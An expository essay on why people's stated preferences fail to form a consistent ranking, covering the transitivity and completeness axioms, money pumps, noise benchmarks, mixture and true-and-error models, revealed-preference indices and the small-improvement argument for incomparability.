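# Why people's stated preferences are inconsistent: incomparable options, changing preferences and unnoticed mistakes

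## What consistent preferences are, and three explanations for inconsistent ones

In decision theory and economics, a preference is a person's comparison of two options, one of which she would rather have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls preferences subjective, because they belong to a particular person, and comparative, because they set one item against another, whereas a word like "good" judges an item on its own. Researchers often collect preferences by asking people to compare options two at a time, and the answers frequently fit no single ranking. For example, somebody might put one job above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Three competing explanations for such inconsistencies are that some options cannot be compared, that preferences change with questioning and experience, and that people make mistakes they do not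 notice.

How often this happens depends a good deal on the questions. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe an online questionnaire about nine holiday packages, each with a city, a hotel grade, a food rating and a price. Comparing every pair takes 36 questions, and only 15% of about 1,300 respondents were consistent throughout. The median respondent was inconsistent in 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. Inconsistency was much rarer in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), where participants compared ways of dividing a budget and 69 of 76 never contradicted themselves in this way. One respondent, however, chose a 25-50-25 split over 42-32-26, then 42-32-26 over 25-32-43, and then 25-32-43 over 25-50-25.

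### The rules that consistent answers obey

Osborne and Rubinstein treat a person's preferences as her answers to an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, she answers that she prefers x, prefers y, or regards them as equally desirable. The last answer, indifference, is demanding because if two options are equally good to her, any small improvement to one makes her prefer it. For example, if she is indifferent between two envelopes that each contain fifty euros, adding a euro to one makes her prefer that envelope.

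In *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, Rubinstein (2012) lists several natural answers that the standard theory excludes, including "They are incomparable", "I have no opinion" and "It depends on the circumstances". A respondent who would have given one of these answers has to tick a different box, so it is unclear what her choice means.

The person's answers form a ranking if they follow two general rules for consistent preferences, which economists call axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. If neither is true for some pair, her preferences are incomplete. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Likewise, if she is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, she must be indifferent between A and C. Answers that lead back to the option they started from, such as A over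 B, B over C and C over A, form a cycle and violate transitivity.

In symbols, write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y" in the person's own estimation. The other notions follow:

- Preference: x ≻ y means x ≽ y and not y ≽ x.
- Indifference: x ~ y means x ≽ y and y ≽ x.
- Completeness: for all x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x.
- Transitivity: for all x, y and z, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Cycle: x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x (or a longer chain of the same kind).

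Preferences can violate transitivity without containing a cycle of strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may call the two cups in every neighbouring pair equally good, but she clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Her answers violate transitivity only because her sense of taste is limited.

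### Why the rules give a ranking, and who needs one

If the answers about a finite set of options are complete and transitive, at least one option is minimal, meaning that no other option is worse. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by adding options one at a time. A single option is trivially minimal. They then compare each new option with the current minimal one, and completeness guarantees that this comparison has an answer. If the new option is at least as good, the old one remains minimal. If the new option is worse, it becomes minimal, because every other option is at least as good as the old minimal one and therefore, by transitivity, better than the new one.

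Repeating this step produces the ranking. We assign the number 1 to the bottom option and any that tie with it, then set them aside. We assign 2 to the bottom of what remains, and so on until nothing is left. The result is a utility function, which gives each option x a number u(x) such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 5, −1 and −17 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1.

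This construction fails if preferences break either of the two rules. If someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, then u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x), so u(x) would have to be larger than itself. If their preferences are incomplete, assigning a number to every option imposes comparisons they never made, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

A complete and transitive ranking of this kind is called a preference ordering, and people who use the answers rely heavily on it. If a person's 36 answers about the nine holiday packages form an ordering, they can predict her choice from any of the 502 possible menus of two or more packages by looking for the highest-ranked package on the menu. If the answers contain a cycle, a menu can have no best option, and the prediction fails. They also use orderings to judge welfare. On one influential view, people are better off the more their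 preferences are satisfied, though its defenders usually want to filter out misinformed preferences first. If a person's preferences form a cycle, a series of changes could count as an improvement at every step and still leave her where she started.

### A tenant with a cycle, and the money pump

A tenant is choosing between flats. Flat A is large and far from work. Flat A+ is the same flat at a slightly lower rent. Flat B is small and close to work. Asked about each pair, she prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+.

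Philosophers' best-known argument against having preferences like these is the money pump. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in the 1920s, and Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes developed it in 1955. Suppose the tenant holds the lease on A and her answers express settled preferences. A letting agent offers her A+ in exchange for A and a fee of ten euros. The fee is less than she will save in rent, so she accepts. He then offers her B for A+ and another ten euros, and finally A for B and another ten. She accepts both offers. She is now back in her original flat with thirty euros less, and the agent can repeat the trades.

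The Stanford Encyclopedia lists two assumptions that the argument needs. The flats can be combined with money, and at each step the tenant would pay some sum, however small, for the swap, no matter how much she has already paid. Even if both assumptions hold, a tenant who knows the agent's plan can avoid the loss. She foresees that if she took B, she would also accept the last swap and end up in A, thirty euros poorer. She prefers to stop at A+, having paid ten euros for a cheaper lease, which is a sensible deal.

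Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) concedes the point and answers it with a different order of offers. In a version with the flats, the tenant again holds A, and the agent tells her in advance about three offers, any of which ends the business once she accepts it. She may pay ten euros to keep A. If she refuses, she may swap A for B at no charge. If she refuses that, she may swap A for A+ at no charge. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take A+ at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and A+, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A for ten euros, and if the fee is small enough, she still prefers to pay and keep A. She therefore pays to keep a flat she already had, even though she knew about all the offers from the start.

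Whether this proves her irrational remains a matter of dispute. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that critics have attacked both steps, the one from cycles to exploitation and the one from exploitation to irrationality. He adds that the classic argument covers only cycles and leaves other failures of transitivity, such as the coffee drinker's, untouched. (Whether incomplete preferences also expose a person to such losses is a separate controversy.)

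For someone who gives the tenant's three answers, a more pressing doubt is whether those answers express settled preferences, as we supposed at the start. If they don't, the pump may not work.

### One set of answers, three stories

One explanation is that the tenant cannot rank the large, distant flat against the small, close one. She cares about both space and her mornings, but has no rate at which she would trade one for the other. Choosing between A+ and A is easy, since only the rent differs. When the choice involves B, she has to pick something even though she has no preference. She picks A over B the first time, perhaps because she was thinking of her books, and B over A+ the next. If she had been indifferent between A and B, the lower rent would have made her prefer A+ to B, but she cannot compare them, so it does not settle the choice. Her answers therefore form a cycle, although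 her preferences are only incomplete. Luce and Raiffa suspected this in 1957, in a remark that Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) quote in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*: intransitivities often occur "when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives".

Another possible explanation is that her view of commuting changed between questions. At first the journey hardly mattered to her, and she ranked A+ first, then A, then B. The comparison with B made her picture the train in January, and by the last question she ranked B first, then A+, then A. Her preferences were complete and transitive at each moment. The cycle appears only because the investigator combined answers from two different orderings. Preferences like hers are malleable, meaning that the question, the act of choosing or experience can alter them. Even the order of the details may be enough. The holiday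 questionnaire included one Paris package twice, with the same facts in a different order. Almost everyone called the two versions equally good, yet a quarter of respondents became inconsistent when they compared each version with a third package.

In the last story, the tenant preferred A+ to A and A to B all along, but when she compared B with A+, she counted the cost of a travel pass twice and ticked B. This was a mistake, meaning a choice she would not stand by once she understood what it implied. Reversing her answer about B and A+ would make her preferences consistent, with A+ at the top, but so would reversing her answer about A and B, which would put B at the top. We can't tell from the three answers alone which of these two was the mistake, and she may not know she made one.

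The example includes the cheaper flat, A+, to rule out indifference as an explanation. If the tenant were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A+ to B because of its slightly lower rent, but she chose B. With only A and B, an investigator could attribute any wavering to indifference. Davidson and Marschak considered interpreting every inconsistency that way in 1959, and remarked that it would probably make indifference "all-pervasive".

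These three explanations are not the only ones. Dohmen and Gerasimou list five common explanations for inconsistent choices under risk, including limited attention and deliberate randomisation, and several of them don't fit neatly into one of the three categories used here. The boundaries between the categories also depend on how "preference" is defined. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) counts something as a preference only if it survives a reasonable stretch of time and irrelevant changes of context. By that definition, the tenant who changed her mind about trains may have incomplete preferences too. Keeping the causes separate seems more useful, since they call for different remedies.

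Some people may also reach a cycle by following a rule correctly. Suppose someone compares two options at a time on three considerations and prefers whichever does better on most of them. If the options rank a-b-c on the first consideration, b-c-a on the second and c-a-b on the third, she will prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether she would keep the rule after seeing that it produces a cycle. The tenant cannot have reached her cycle this way. A+ is at least as good as A in every respect, so any majority that puts A above B also puts A+ above B.

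These explanations apply only if the options were the same in every question. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* repeats Kenneth Arrow's requirement that the description of an option include everything that matters to the person. If the tenant assumed that A came with a parking space in one question and without it in another, she compared four flats and her preferences don't form a cycle. But an investigator with enough freedom to redescribe options could explain away every inconsistency, so Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference.

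### Stated preferences and paid choices

The tenant answered questions without signing a lease, so her answers are stated preferences. In other experiments the choices have real payoffs, most often through lotteries, which are options that pay stated amounts with stated probabilities. The research on inconsistency uses both, and economists have long argued about whether to trust unpaid answers. Many hold that people take care and answer truthfully only when money is at stake. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1979 that laboratory payments usually involve contrived gambles for small sums, and that people often know how they would act in a real situation and have no particular reason to hide it.

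Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, tested this with 955 participants in Nairobi, using a pair of problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, people choose between a certain prize and a gamble with an 89% chance of the same prize, a 10% chance of five times as much and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of the prize and a 10% chance of five times as much. The second problem is the first with an 89% chance of the prize removed from both options, so expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, requires anyone who prefers the certain prize in the first to prefer the 11% chance in the second. Many people choose the certain prize in the first but the 10% chance of the larger prize in the second. The prize was either 100 or 10,000 Kenyan shillings, and the largest possible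 win, about $400, was four or five months' income for a typical participant. Higher stakes produced more departures from the theory. Hypothetical choices over large sums also matched real choices over large sums more closely than real choices over small sums did.

That is decent support for taking stated preferences seriously, but participants who played for real money made only one choice each, because paying for several choices can distort them. The paid results therefore compare groups and cannot show that any one person was inconsistent. Dohmen and Gerasimou did follow individuals through repeated choices between money lotteries. By the last of five rounds, the choices of 57.5% of their 308 participants fitted a strict ranking, but those of a large minority still did not. To study preferences about flats, careers and medical treatments, investigators can often use only hypothetical questions.

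The first check is to repeat the questions, to see whether the inconsistency exceeds noise, the random variation in a person's answers to the same question. The second is to consider whether the options can be compared at all, and to let people decline to choose. The third is to vary how the questions are asked, and to track preferences as people make choices and gain experience. The last is to show people their conflicting answers and ask whether any was a mistake, and to look separately for mistakes they still don't notice.

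## Checking whether the inconsistency is more than random slips

The tenant who preferred A+ to A, A to B and B to A+ answered each question once. People who answer the same question twice often change their answer, sometimes within minutes, so an investigator first needs to know how many such cycles random error alone would produce. *Testing Transitivity* (2021) lists random error as one possible source of an apparent violation of transitivity, alongside changing preferences, differences between individuals and preferences that really are intransitive. Random error is the easiest of these to check because the investigator only has to repeat the questions.

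### How many cycles slips alone produce

Suppose a person truly ranks A over B over C, but on each question has a small chance e of giving the wrong answer. We can call such an answer a slip. Slips can produce a cycle in two ways. She may answer correctly on A and B and on B and C, and slip on A and C, which happens with probability (1 − e)²e. Or she may slip on the first two pairs and get the last one right, with probability e²(1 − e). Adding these gives

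P(cycle) = (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If e, the chance of a slip on each choice, is 0.1, about 9% of people with consistent rankings would still give circular answers. One cycle from one person is therefore weak evidence of anything more than a slip.

We can't observe e directly, but we can estimate it by asking people the same question twice. A person contradicts herself if she answers correctly once and wrongly once, in either order. The probability of this is 2e(1 − e), or 18% when e is 0.1. Cycles should therefore be half as common as these contradictions.

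| Chance of a slip | Contradiction on a repeated question | Cycle among three options |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.75% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 20% | 32% | 16% |

If people contradict themselves 18% of the time and a quarter of their answers about sets of three options are circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), random slips from a fixed ranking are not enough to explain the cycles.

Repeating the questions also helps with a single person. If the tenant really ranks A+ over A over B and slips 10% of the time, she has only an 8% chance of repeating her original cycle when she answers all three questions again. If her preferences really are cyclic and she slips equally often, the chance is 73%. A second identical cycle is therefore much stronger evidence of cyclic preferences than the first, although she could also be making the same mistake each time.

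Slips could account for much of the inconsistency in the holiday questionnaire. If people slipped on just under 8% of their answers, about 7% of sets of three would be inconsistent on average, the same share as for the median respondent. The comparison is rough, since respondents could also call two packages equally good, but it suggests that most people would give some inconsistent answers to a questionnaire of that length even if they had a ranking.

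The number of cycles is also a poor guide to how far a person's answers are from a consistent ranking. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) give an example with options numbered 0 to 101, where a person prefers the larger number in every pair but one. If the exception is the pair 0 and 2, her answers contain one cycle of three options. If it is 0 and 101, they contain a hundred such cycles, one for each number in between. In both cases, reversing that one answer restores the ranking.

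### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule that cycles occur half as often as contradictions assumes that a person has one stable ranking without ties, is equally likely to slip on every pair, and makes each slip independently of the others. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

The tenant would hardly ever slip when comparing A+ with A, since only the rent differs. If she never slips there and slips with probability e on each of the other two pairs, her chance of a cycle is still e(1 − e), but the benchmark should be half the contradiction rate on the two hard questions rather than half the average over all three. A more cautious benchmark, which works for any mix of easy and hard questions, is the largest of the three slip rates. The chance of a cycle cannot exceed it as long as all three rates are below one half. If the least stable question produces contradictions 18%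 of the time, its slip rate is 10%, so slips can produce cycles at most 10% of the time.

A person who remembers her first answer may repeat it to look consistent, which makes the slip rate seem lower than it is and the cycles harder to explain as slips. Experimenters therefore place unrelated questions between the repetitions. Practice can also affect the slip rate. In the lottery experiment by Dohmen and Gerasimou, nearly twice as many participants made choices that fitted a strict ranking in the last round as in the first, though they received no feedback. An error rate measured in experienced participants would therefore be too low for beginners.

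Then there is indifference. Someone who regards two options as equally good may choose by tossing a mental coin, and will contradict herself half the time without making any error. About a quarter of Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants behaved as if they had a stable ordering through all 75 decisions, and around half of this group appeared to be indifferent between at least two different lotteries. Treating all their changes of answer as slips would overstate how error-prone they were. (Noise can also make people's choices between lotteries disagree with the prices they put on them, a problem for which *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) derives separate tests.)

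Consistent answers also don't establish that a person has a ranking. Three questions have eight possible sets of answers, of which only two are cycles, so someone who answers at random will look consistent three times out of four. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that several other procedures with a random element also give transitive answers to three questions with fairly high probability. Having few cycles is therefore weak evidence of a ranking unless the person also gives the same answers when the questions are repeated.

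### Two experiments that set out to produce cycles

Researchers who look for real cycles usually start with a theory of how people might form them, then choose options for which the theory predicts a cycle. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. He varied the three candidates' intelligence, looks and wealth so that students would produce a cycle if they followed the majority rule described earlier and preferred whoever did better on most qualities. Seventeen students gave circular answers, all in the direction this rule predicts.

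The 17 students whose choices formed a cycle were 27% of May's sample. This is slightly above 25%, the most we would expect from equal slip rates, even if everyone were guessing. The result suggests more than random slips, but the students compared each pair only once, so we cannot estimate how often they would have contradicted themselves, and one very difficult comparison could have produced many of the cycles. The fact that all 17 cycles went in the same direction is also weaker evidence than it seems. If people share a ranking and slip 10% of the time, the cycle that needs one slip is nine times as common as the reverse cycle, which needs two.

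Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) dealt with the lack of repetition by repeating the choices. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, which made those of neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. Such a person would prefer each gamble to the next, yet prefer the last to the first.

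Tversky selected eight participants in a preliminary session because they seemed likely to behave this way. They compared each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between. *Intransitive and Transitive Preferences* points out that he also kept the sessions fairly close together and controlled the context, to leave less room for preferences to change. Since people did not always choose the same gamble from a pair, he counted an option as preferred if a person chose it at least half the time. He then tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. He concluded that most participants violated it.

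Both the statistics and the criterion have been criticised. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation in only one of the eight participants. According to *Risky decision making*, several later experiments also failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. The criticism of the criterion is more fundamental, because it would apply even if the statistical evidence for the violations had been strong.

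### A different ranking on different days

Regenwetter and colleagues explain the problem with a story about a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. Out of 30 choices between each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. By Tversky's criterion her preferences are intransitive. But she always picks the place closer to where she has just been teaching, and her Monday, Wednesday and Friday classes are in different buildings. She has a consistent ranking by distance on each day, and the cycle appears only when Jim combines the days.

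Weak stochastic transitivity suits a person who has one ranking and sometimes slips. A person who moves between several rankings can violate it without ever having a cyclic preference. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a mixture model, in which a person has a ranking whenever she chooses, but not necessarily the same one each time. The model still excludes some patterns. Suppose the adviser of a second student, Bob, chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. Under the mixture model, the adviser would rank B above A at most 10% of the time and C above B at most 10% of the time. He would therefore rank A above B and B above C at least 80% of the time, so he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time, rather than 70%.

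Writing P(AB) for the probability of choosing A over B, the general condition is

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1,

and the same must hold however we label the three options. This is known as the triangle inequality. Jim's adviser satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, while for Bob's adviser the sum is 1.1.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to results from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that violations were about as rare as expected by chance. They concluded that the evidence for intransitive preferences was unconvincing, even for options designed to produce them.

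A person whose ranking changes from question to question still gives an investigator inconsistent answers, and it remains unclear which ranking to use for predicting her choices or judging what is good for her. If the tenant's view of commuting depends on the weather, then under the mixture model she has no cyclic preference, but no single ranking fits her three answers. Cycles above the slip benchmark also need not come from cyclic preferences. If Jim's adviser drew one of her three rankings at random for each choice, she would contradict herself on 44% of repeated questions and give circular answers to a third of triples, well above the 22% that the slip rule allows.

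### Whether some real cycles survive

In a comment, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agreed that the evidence against transitivity was underwhelming, but argued that the triangle inequality could miss real cycles. Suppose a person answers all three questions in each of 100 sessions. In 66 of them she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she gives exactly the reverse answers. Every session contains a cycle, but overall she chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%. These percentages satisfy the triangle inequality and are almost identical to those for Jim's adviser. An experimenter who has only the percentages for each pair cannot tell the two cases apart. Tversky's surviving data are in that form, so nobody can now check which case his participants resembled.

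Birnbaum's alternative is to keep each session's answers together. His true-and-error model assumes that a person's preferences, cyclic or not, stay fixed within a session, and that independent slips disturb her answers. The experimenter asks each question twice per session, with other questions in between. If p is the probability that she truly prefers a safe gamble to a risky one in a given session, she chooses the safe gamble both times with probability

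p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

either because she prefers it and doesn't slip, or because she prefers the risky gamble and slips twice. The probability of a contradiction is 2e(1 − e), whatever p is. The slip rate can therefore be estimated separately for each question, without assuming that the person has the same preferences in every session, or that those preferences are transitive.

He illustrates the difference with invented data from 200 sessions, of which 71 show the same cycle. The overall percentages satisfy the triangle inequality, so the data pass the mixture test. The true-and-error model fits the data almost perfectly if the person has a cyclic preference in 66% of sessions, a transitive ranking in the other 34%, and slips on about a fifth of questions. No version of the model with only transitive rankings fits nearly as well.

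Much of the dispute is about whether a person's choices are independent of one another or only her slips are. Regenwetter and colleagues treat each choice as a fresh draw, so that a person's answer about A and B is unrelated to her answer about A and C a few minutes later. Birnbaum assumes only that the slips are independent, and he reports that the available data fit this assumption better. His assumption seems more plausible for someone like the tenant, whose view of commuting is unlikely to change completely between one question and the next and then change back.

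Other researchers have found cycles that they think noise cannot explain. Butler and Pogrebna, in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018), used lotteries in which A will probably pay more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. For example, suppose A pays 2, 4 or 9 euros with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 euros on average, but when they are played against each other, A beats B five times out of nine, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. Someone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, a cycle like that of May's students. Butler and Pogrebna reported cycles in the direction this rule predicts.

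In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2022), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani used response times as well as choice frequencies to infer preferences. People tend to choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when they are nearly indifferent, so response times give information about the strength of a preference that choice frequencies alone do not. With both measures, the researchers could sometimes establish which option a person really preferred without assuming a particular form of noise. In two datasets, they attributed 19% and 14% of the cycles they could classify to intransitive preferences. Together, these results suggest that real cycles exist but are a minority, and that researchers find them mostly where the options encourage people to use a rule that produces cycles.

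### Cycles that appear when researchers pool people

The story of Jim's adviser works equally well with three people instead of three days. If a third of a group ranks A-B-C, a third B-C-A and a third C-A-B, two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785, and it can mislead any researcher who collects a few answers from each of many people and analyses the percentages as if they came from one typical person.

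*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reports a milder inconsistency in an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These choices don't form a cycle, but if everyone had the same tastes and only the strength of preference affected how reliably people choose, KitKat should have beaten fruit snacks more than 84% of the time. One could conclude that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, which makes choices between them noisier.

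A simpler explanation for the percentages is that people have different rankings and never waver from them. The percentages come out exactly right if 58% of people rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks last; 3% rank KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's; 23% rank fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's; and 16% rank fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat. Si developed a statistical test for whether differences between people could explain such data and applied it to the snack experiment and to another in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people explained the results better than differences in how hard the pairs were to compare. That explanation fitted more of the real data while ruling out more of the patterns that random answers would produce, so it didn't fit better merely because it could fit any data.

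Differences between people cannot explain every pattern. If 90% choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, and only 60% choose A over C, no mixture of people with fixed rankings could produce those percentages, for the same reason that Bob's adviser was impossible. But researchers can't tell from pooled percentages why a particular person is inconsistent. For that, they need several answers from that person.

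### Testing choices from budgets

Asking one person hundreds of pairwise questions is tedious, so economists often give her a budget and let her choose any combination of goods she can afford, then repeat this at other prices. Suppose two goods cost 1 and 2 per unit, and she spends 12 on 2 units of the first and 5 of the second, written (2, 5). When the prices are 2 and 1, she spends 12 on (5, 2). At the first prices, (5, 2) would have cost 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9, so she could have bought it and spent the remaining 3 on more of either good. If she always wants more, choosing (2, 5) shows that she prefers it to (5, 2). At the second prices, (2, 5) would also have cost only 9, so choosing (5, 2) shows the opposite.

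The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out this kind of contradiction. Each purchase shows that she regards the bundle she bought as at least as good as any other she could have afforded, and better than any that cost less. Under GARP, a chain of these comparisons cannot lead back to the bundle it started from if any of them is "better than" rather than "at least as good as". The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a person's purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with the amount of each good would lead her to make them. Satisfying GARP is therefore the equivalent, for purchases, of giving answers that fit a ranking.

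GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and almost everyone who makes enough choices fails it. The usual measure of how badly they fail is Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index. We shrink every budget to a fraction e of its size, and treat a purchased bundle as preferred to another only if the other fits within the smaller budget. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, a fraction of 0.75 reduces each budget from 12 to 9. The rejected bundle then costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so neither comparison is strict and GARP holds. At any higher fraction the contradiction remains, so the index is 0.75. Economists interpret this to mean that she may have wasted up to a quarter of her money through inconsistency.

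Other indices score the same two purchases differently. The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of choices that are consistent with each other, here one out of two. The money pump index measures how much a trader could gain, as a share of her total spending, by buying each bundle at the lower price and selling it to her at the higher price she paid. Here the trader would gain 3 on each bundle, or 6 out of 24, which is 25%.

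*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to an experiment in which 154 participants each made 50 choices. In each choice, they divided tokens between three accounts, only one of which would pay out, at prices that changed every round. They knew that one account had a one-in-three chance of paying, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two. Only 20 participants (13%) satisfied GARP perfectly, but most came close, with a median index of about 0.96. The results were similar in a companion experiment with known probabilities, described in *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025), where 16% were perfectly consistent and 63% scored above 0.95.

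Counting cycles makes the inconsistency look much worse than the index does. The median participant in the 2026 study had ten cycles, but the least consistent 5% had more than nine million each, because a few contradictory purchases can be part of a huge number of longer cycles.

With three accounts, researchers can also separate direct contradictions between two purchases from cycles that need three or more. This distinction disappears with only two goods, because any longer cycle then contains a direct contradiction. Everyone in the 2026 study who violated GARP had at least one direct contradiction, and only 25 participants had a longer cycle without one. For all but four people, removing the direct contradictions alone required the same reduction in budgets as removing all cycles.

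Household shopping gives a similar result. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, studied a year of daily purchases by 1,664 Danish households. Dropping the transitivity requirement changed a household's efficiency score in only 7.7% of their calculations on average. In the rest, the score was due entirely to direct contradictions, where a household seems to prefer one basket to another and later the reverse.

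So transitivity plays a surprisingly small part in these violations, which fits the failure to reproduce Tversky's results. But these data may understate its part. The budgets came from a computer or a supermarket and were not designed to provoke circular choices, as May's marriage partners were. And when someone's choices already contain many direct contradictions, a real cycle may add nothing to the score.

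The meaning of the direct contradictions is more disputed. Dembo and colleagues treat them as failures of completeness, since a person with complete and stable preferences who chose without error would not produce them. But slips or a change of mind between rounds would also produce them. Crawford and Pless show that the same pair of purchases can be explained equally well as a failure to get the best value under fixed preferences or as perfect choices under changing preferences. They adopt the first explanation because the failure can be measured in money.

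The Danish households' average efficiency score was 0.51, which Crawford and Pless interpret as a waste of almost half the budget, but this figure is probably better taken as an upper limit on waste than as an estimate of it. Two earlier studies of shopping data reported averages of 0.97 and 0.99. Those studies added purchases up by month and had about 25 observations per household, compared with an average of 129 shopping days for the Danish households, and more observations mean more chances to be inconsistent. Crawford and Pless also had to fill in 98% of the prices, because the data include a price only when the household bought the product that day. They drew the missing prices at random from those recorded for the same product on other occasions. Finally, a household that runs out of coffee on Monday and soap on Tuesday has different needs on the two days, so its purchases can look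 inefficient in a test that assumes the same preferences every day.

We can also learn little about a person's consistency in one setting from an index measured in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, matched the supermarket records of 1,055 Chinese shoppers with their choices in an investment experiment, and found no correlation between the two consistency scores, whichever index they used. Scores from different experimental tasks did correlate moderately. An investigator therefore cannot estimate the noise in the tenant's answers from her grocery shopping, and has to ask her about the flats again.

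## Why some options may be impossible to compare

Suppose the tenant answers each of her three questions twenty times. She chooses A+ over A every time, but she chooses A over B, and A+ over B, only about half the time. Ordinary slips are a poor explanation, since she would have to be guessing on two of the three questions. Indifference between A and B doesn't fit her answers either, because the lower rent would then make her choose A+ over B every time. Perhaps she has no ranking of the large, distant flat against the small, close one.

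### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers' main argument that some options are incomparable starts from three premises, which for the flats are:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

Now suppose that A and B were equally good. Since A+ is better than A, it would also be better than anything exactly as good as A, and so better than B. The third premise rules this out. A and B are therefore not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better, so they are incomparable. (Many philosophers, including those behind the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, call such options incommensurable, and reserve "incomparable" for options that stand in no positive relation of value at all.)

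The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the argument in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* quotes the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's 1974 version, in which a woman seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she doesn't. Joseph Raz's 1986 example is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Ruth Chang, who named the argument in 2002, compared careers in law and philosophy and added $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

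The premises can be about the flats or about the tenant, and the two are easy to confuse. Premises about the flats lead to the conclusion that space, travelling time and rent do not determine which flat is better, while premises about the tenant lead to the conclusion that her preferences are incomplete. Neither conclusion implies the other. She may have no preference only because she has never thought about commuting, while a friend who knows her well can see that B would suit her better. She may also firmly prefer one flat even if nothing about the flats determines which is better.

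Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, count one option as better than another only if it ranks higher in every preference ordering that a person could fittingly hold. If some fitting orderings rank flat A above flat B and others rank B above A, the flats are incomparable. Two tenants could then choose different flats, each with complete and stable preferences, and neither would be wrong. To explain one person's inconsistent answers, an investigator therefore needs a claim about that person's preferences, not only about the flats.

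### Several utility functions instead of one

Robert Aumann worked out a theory of utility without completeness in 1962. In the model that economists later developed from this idea, a person has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only if it scores higher under all of them. Suppose the tenant scores A at 8 for space and 2 for location, and B at 2 for space and 8 for location. She is sure that both matter but not how much, and can accept a weight of 60% on either one and 40% on the other. A+'s rent is 20 euros a month lower than A's, which adds 0.2 points under either weighting. She therefore prefers A+ to A, but she doesn't prefer either of them to B, or B to either of them, because B scores higher than both under one weighting and lower under the other.

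| Flat | 60% on space | 60% on location |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| A | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 4.4 | 5.6 |

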